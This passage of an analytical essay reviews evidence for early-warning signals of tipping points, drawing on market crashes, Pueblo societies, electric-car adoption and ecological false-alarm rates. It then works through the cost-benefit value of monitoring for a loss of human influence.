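Guttal and colleagues tested the theory on markets, which have far better data than most human systems. They took about four years of daily prices before each of the Dow Jones crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, removed the long-term trend, and measured autocorrelation and variance in moving windows of 500 trading days. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but autocorrelation showed little or no upward trend. They also found no slowing before crashes in two other American indices or in the German and British ones.

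The formulas suggest that if variance rises while autocorrelation doesn't, the shocks have grown stronger and the recovery rate has stayed the same. Guttal and colleagues conclude that markets probably crashed far from any tipping point because growing fluctuations pushed them out of a state that was still stable.

Rising variance was a fairly good alarm. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, there were 16 episodes of strongly rising variance. Nine came before a major crash or a lesser crisis, and seven were false alarms. An episode preceded every major crash, but the lead time varied widely. One episode began less than two months before the oil shock of 1973. Another began in December 1995, more than four years before the dot-com crash, so anyone who sold their shares then missed most of the boom.

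Other researchers disagree about markets. Guttal and colleagues mention a study that claims to find slowing in housing data before 2008. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* treats crashes as critical transitions and looks for flickering, in which strong shocks briefly push a system into its other state and back before it finally tips.

Human influence could also fail in the way Guttal and colleagues describe. If each new generation of AI disrupted jobs and elections more than the last, variance would rise without any slowing in recovery, and a large enough disruption could tip a society that had been recovering normally.

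### Pueblo villages

The best evidence of slowing in whole societies comes from the American Southwest, where archaeologists can date the wood in Pueblo buildings to the year the tree was cut. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses these dates as a yearly record of construction from about AD 500 to 1300. In that period, Pueblo societies went through five transformations in which building activity collapsed and people changed where they lived and how they made their houses and pottery.

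Scheffer and colleagues measured autocorrelation in moving windows of 60 years, or 20 years for the two shortest periods. It rose before all but one of the transformations, and they estimated the probability of such a set of rises occurring by chance at 0.0038. Variance rose too. Bad harvests alone don't explain the pattern, because in some periods similar or worse harvests had occurred earlier without a collapse. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that inequality, crowding and violence had weakened people's acceptance of the established way of life, so unrest took longer to die down.

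The exception is the most dramatic case, the departure of the entire remaining farming population from the Four Corners region in the late 1200s. Neither autocorrelation nor variance rose steadily beforehand. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to outside causes, including the climate, but say the short record may be too noisy to show a rise.

The study shows that whole societies can slow down before they change, which the market data don't show. But it covers only periods that ended in a collapse, so it can't be used to estimate how often autocorrelation rose without one. It also relies on a single series, building activity, and a slowdown in that series doesn't show that economic, political and religious life shared one mode.

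*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two Pueblo regions. In Mesa Verde the change brought fragmentation and violence, while in Zuni people moved to a more inclusive and stable society. Settlement sizes became markedly more variable before both changes, though more so in Mesa Verde. A signal may therefore show that a society is about to change but not whether the change will be a disaster.

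### The switch to electric cars

Global Tipping Points (2023) applied the same method to a modern market, using combustion-engine cars' share of car sales from 2009 to 2019. In the United Kingdom, France, Germany and China, that share fell abruptly in 2020. Autocorrelation and variance had risen beforehand in three of the four countries, but the change in autocorrelation was unconvincing in Germany. In the United States, where the share did not fall abruptly, neither measure rose.

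The American result is valuable because most studies of warning signals don't include a case in which nothing tipped. It has also held up so far. *The point of no return* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that American sales of electric vehicles fell by 28% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, after the government withdrew its purchase incentives.

Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles*. They found rising autocorrelation and variance in Europe and China but no consistent signal in the United States. Their European series adds together Germany, France and the United Kingdom, so the weak German result no longer appears separately. Each moving window also covers half the record, so the smoothly rising curves contain only two windows' worth of independent data.

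For used cars, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, timed recoveries directly, using daily figures from 2018 to 2023 for the share of views on a British sales website that went to adverts for electric cars. Interest in electric cars jumped after five events and then fell back. It took more than six times as long to fall three quarters of the way back after fuel prices rose in June 2022 as it did after the government brought forward its ban on new petrol cars in November 2020.

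The apparent sixfold fall in the recovery rate may reflect a difference between the two shocks. An announcement is news for a few days, whereas a high fuel price gives people a reason to look at electric cars for as long as it lasts. Interest may have stayed high in 2022 because the shock continued, not because the market had become slower to recover. Boulton and colleagues say they can't judge the significance of a trend over five events, but they also found rising autocorrelation and variance in the daily data.

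Warning signals are easier to look for in the car market than in human influence over society. Everyone in the market makes roughly the same choice, the data are frequent, and interest returns to normal within days or weeks, so a five-year record contains many recoveries. Even so, the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* says researchers need better indicators to judge how close a system is to tipping.

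### How often alarms are right

Dakos and colleagues reviewed two decades of research on early warnings across all fields and found that most case studies reported success. That result probably makes the method look better than it is, because many researchers start from a change they already know about and look for a signal before it.

A large ecological test gave much worse results. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) reports that Burthe and colleagues examined 126 long records of plants and animals in seas and lakes. For variance, 9% of cases were correct alarms, 53% were false alarms and 38% were missed changes. The figures for autocorrelation were 13%, 47% and 40%. So only about 15% of the variance alarms and 21% of the autocorrelation alarms were correct. These results from wild populations may not apply to societies, but they are a reason not to trust a signal just because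 it worked in a few famous cases.

### What an alarm would be worth

Guttal and colleagues say that acting on such signals requires weighing the costs and benefits. To illustrate this for human influence, suppose there is a 0.2 probability that society is approaching a tipping point, a 0.4 probability that it is drifting towards a loss of influence, and a 0.4 probability that no loss is coming. A monitoring programme raises an alarm with probability 0.6 if a tipping point is near and 0.1 in each of the other cases.

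| | Before monitoring | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching a tipping point | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Drifting towards loss | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| No loss | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Any loss of influence | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

An alarm raises the probability of loss from 0.60 to 0.80, but silence lowers it only to 0.55. Even a detector that gave an alarm before every tipping point and never otherwise would leave the probability at 0.50 after silence, because it cannot detect drift.

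The monitoring is useful only if its result could change what people do. A precaution that would certainly prevent the loss, whether by tipping or by drift, is worth taking when the probability of loss is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the damage it would prevent. A government should therefore take a precaution that costs 30% of the damage even without an alarm, and reject one that costs 90% even with an alarm. The result matters only if the cost is between 55% and 80% of the damage. Monitoring saves the most when the precaution costs 60% of the damage, but even then it saves an average of only 4% of the damage, so a programme that costs more than that isn't worth running.

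An alarm is more useful for deciding on measures that work only against a tipping point, such as emergency limits on corporate lobbying to weaken the links between domains. An alarm raises the probability of a tipping point from 0.2 to 0.6, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.1. Monitoring can therefore change the decision if the measure costs between 10% and 60% of the damage, and it saves up to 8% of the damage. The same alarm weakens the case for measures against drift because it lowers the probability of drift from 0.4 to 0.2.

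False alarms quickly reduce these benefits. If the probability of a false alarm were 0.3 instead of 0.1, an alarm would raise the probability of loss only to 0.67. Given the ecological record, 0.1 may well be too low.

Watching levels could be worth more. Suppose an alarm based on a set of minimum levels goes off with probability 0.7 under drift, 0.3 before a tipping point, where influence may still be high, and 0.1 if no loss is coming. An alarm then raises the probability of loss to 0.89, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.42. With the precaution that works against both kinds of loss, watching levels saves up to 11% of the damage, nearly three times as much as looking for slowing. These probabilities are also assumptions, and someone who favours the single-mode view would choose others. With a probability of 0.5 for a tipping point and 0.1 for drift, looking for slowing would save up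 to 10%.

An agency that already collects monthly figures to check its minimum levels can calculate the autocorrelation of those figures at almost no extra cost, so it may as well. A separate programme to detect slowing in courts or parliaments would be hard to justify, because it would need decades of data before it could give a reliable alarm.
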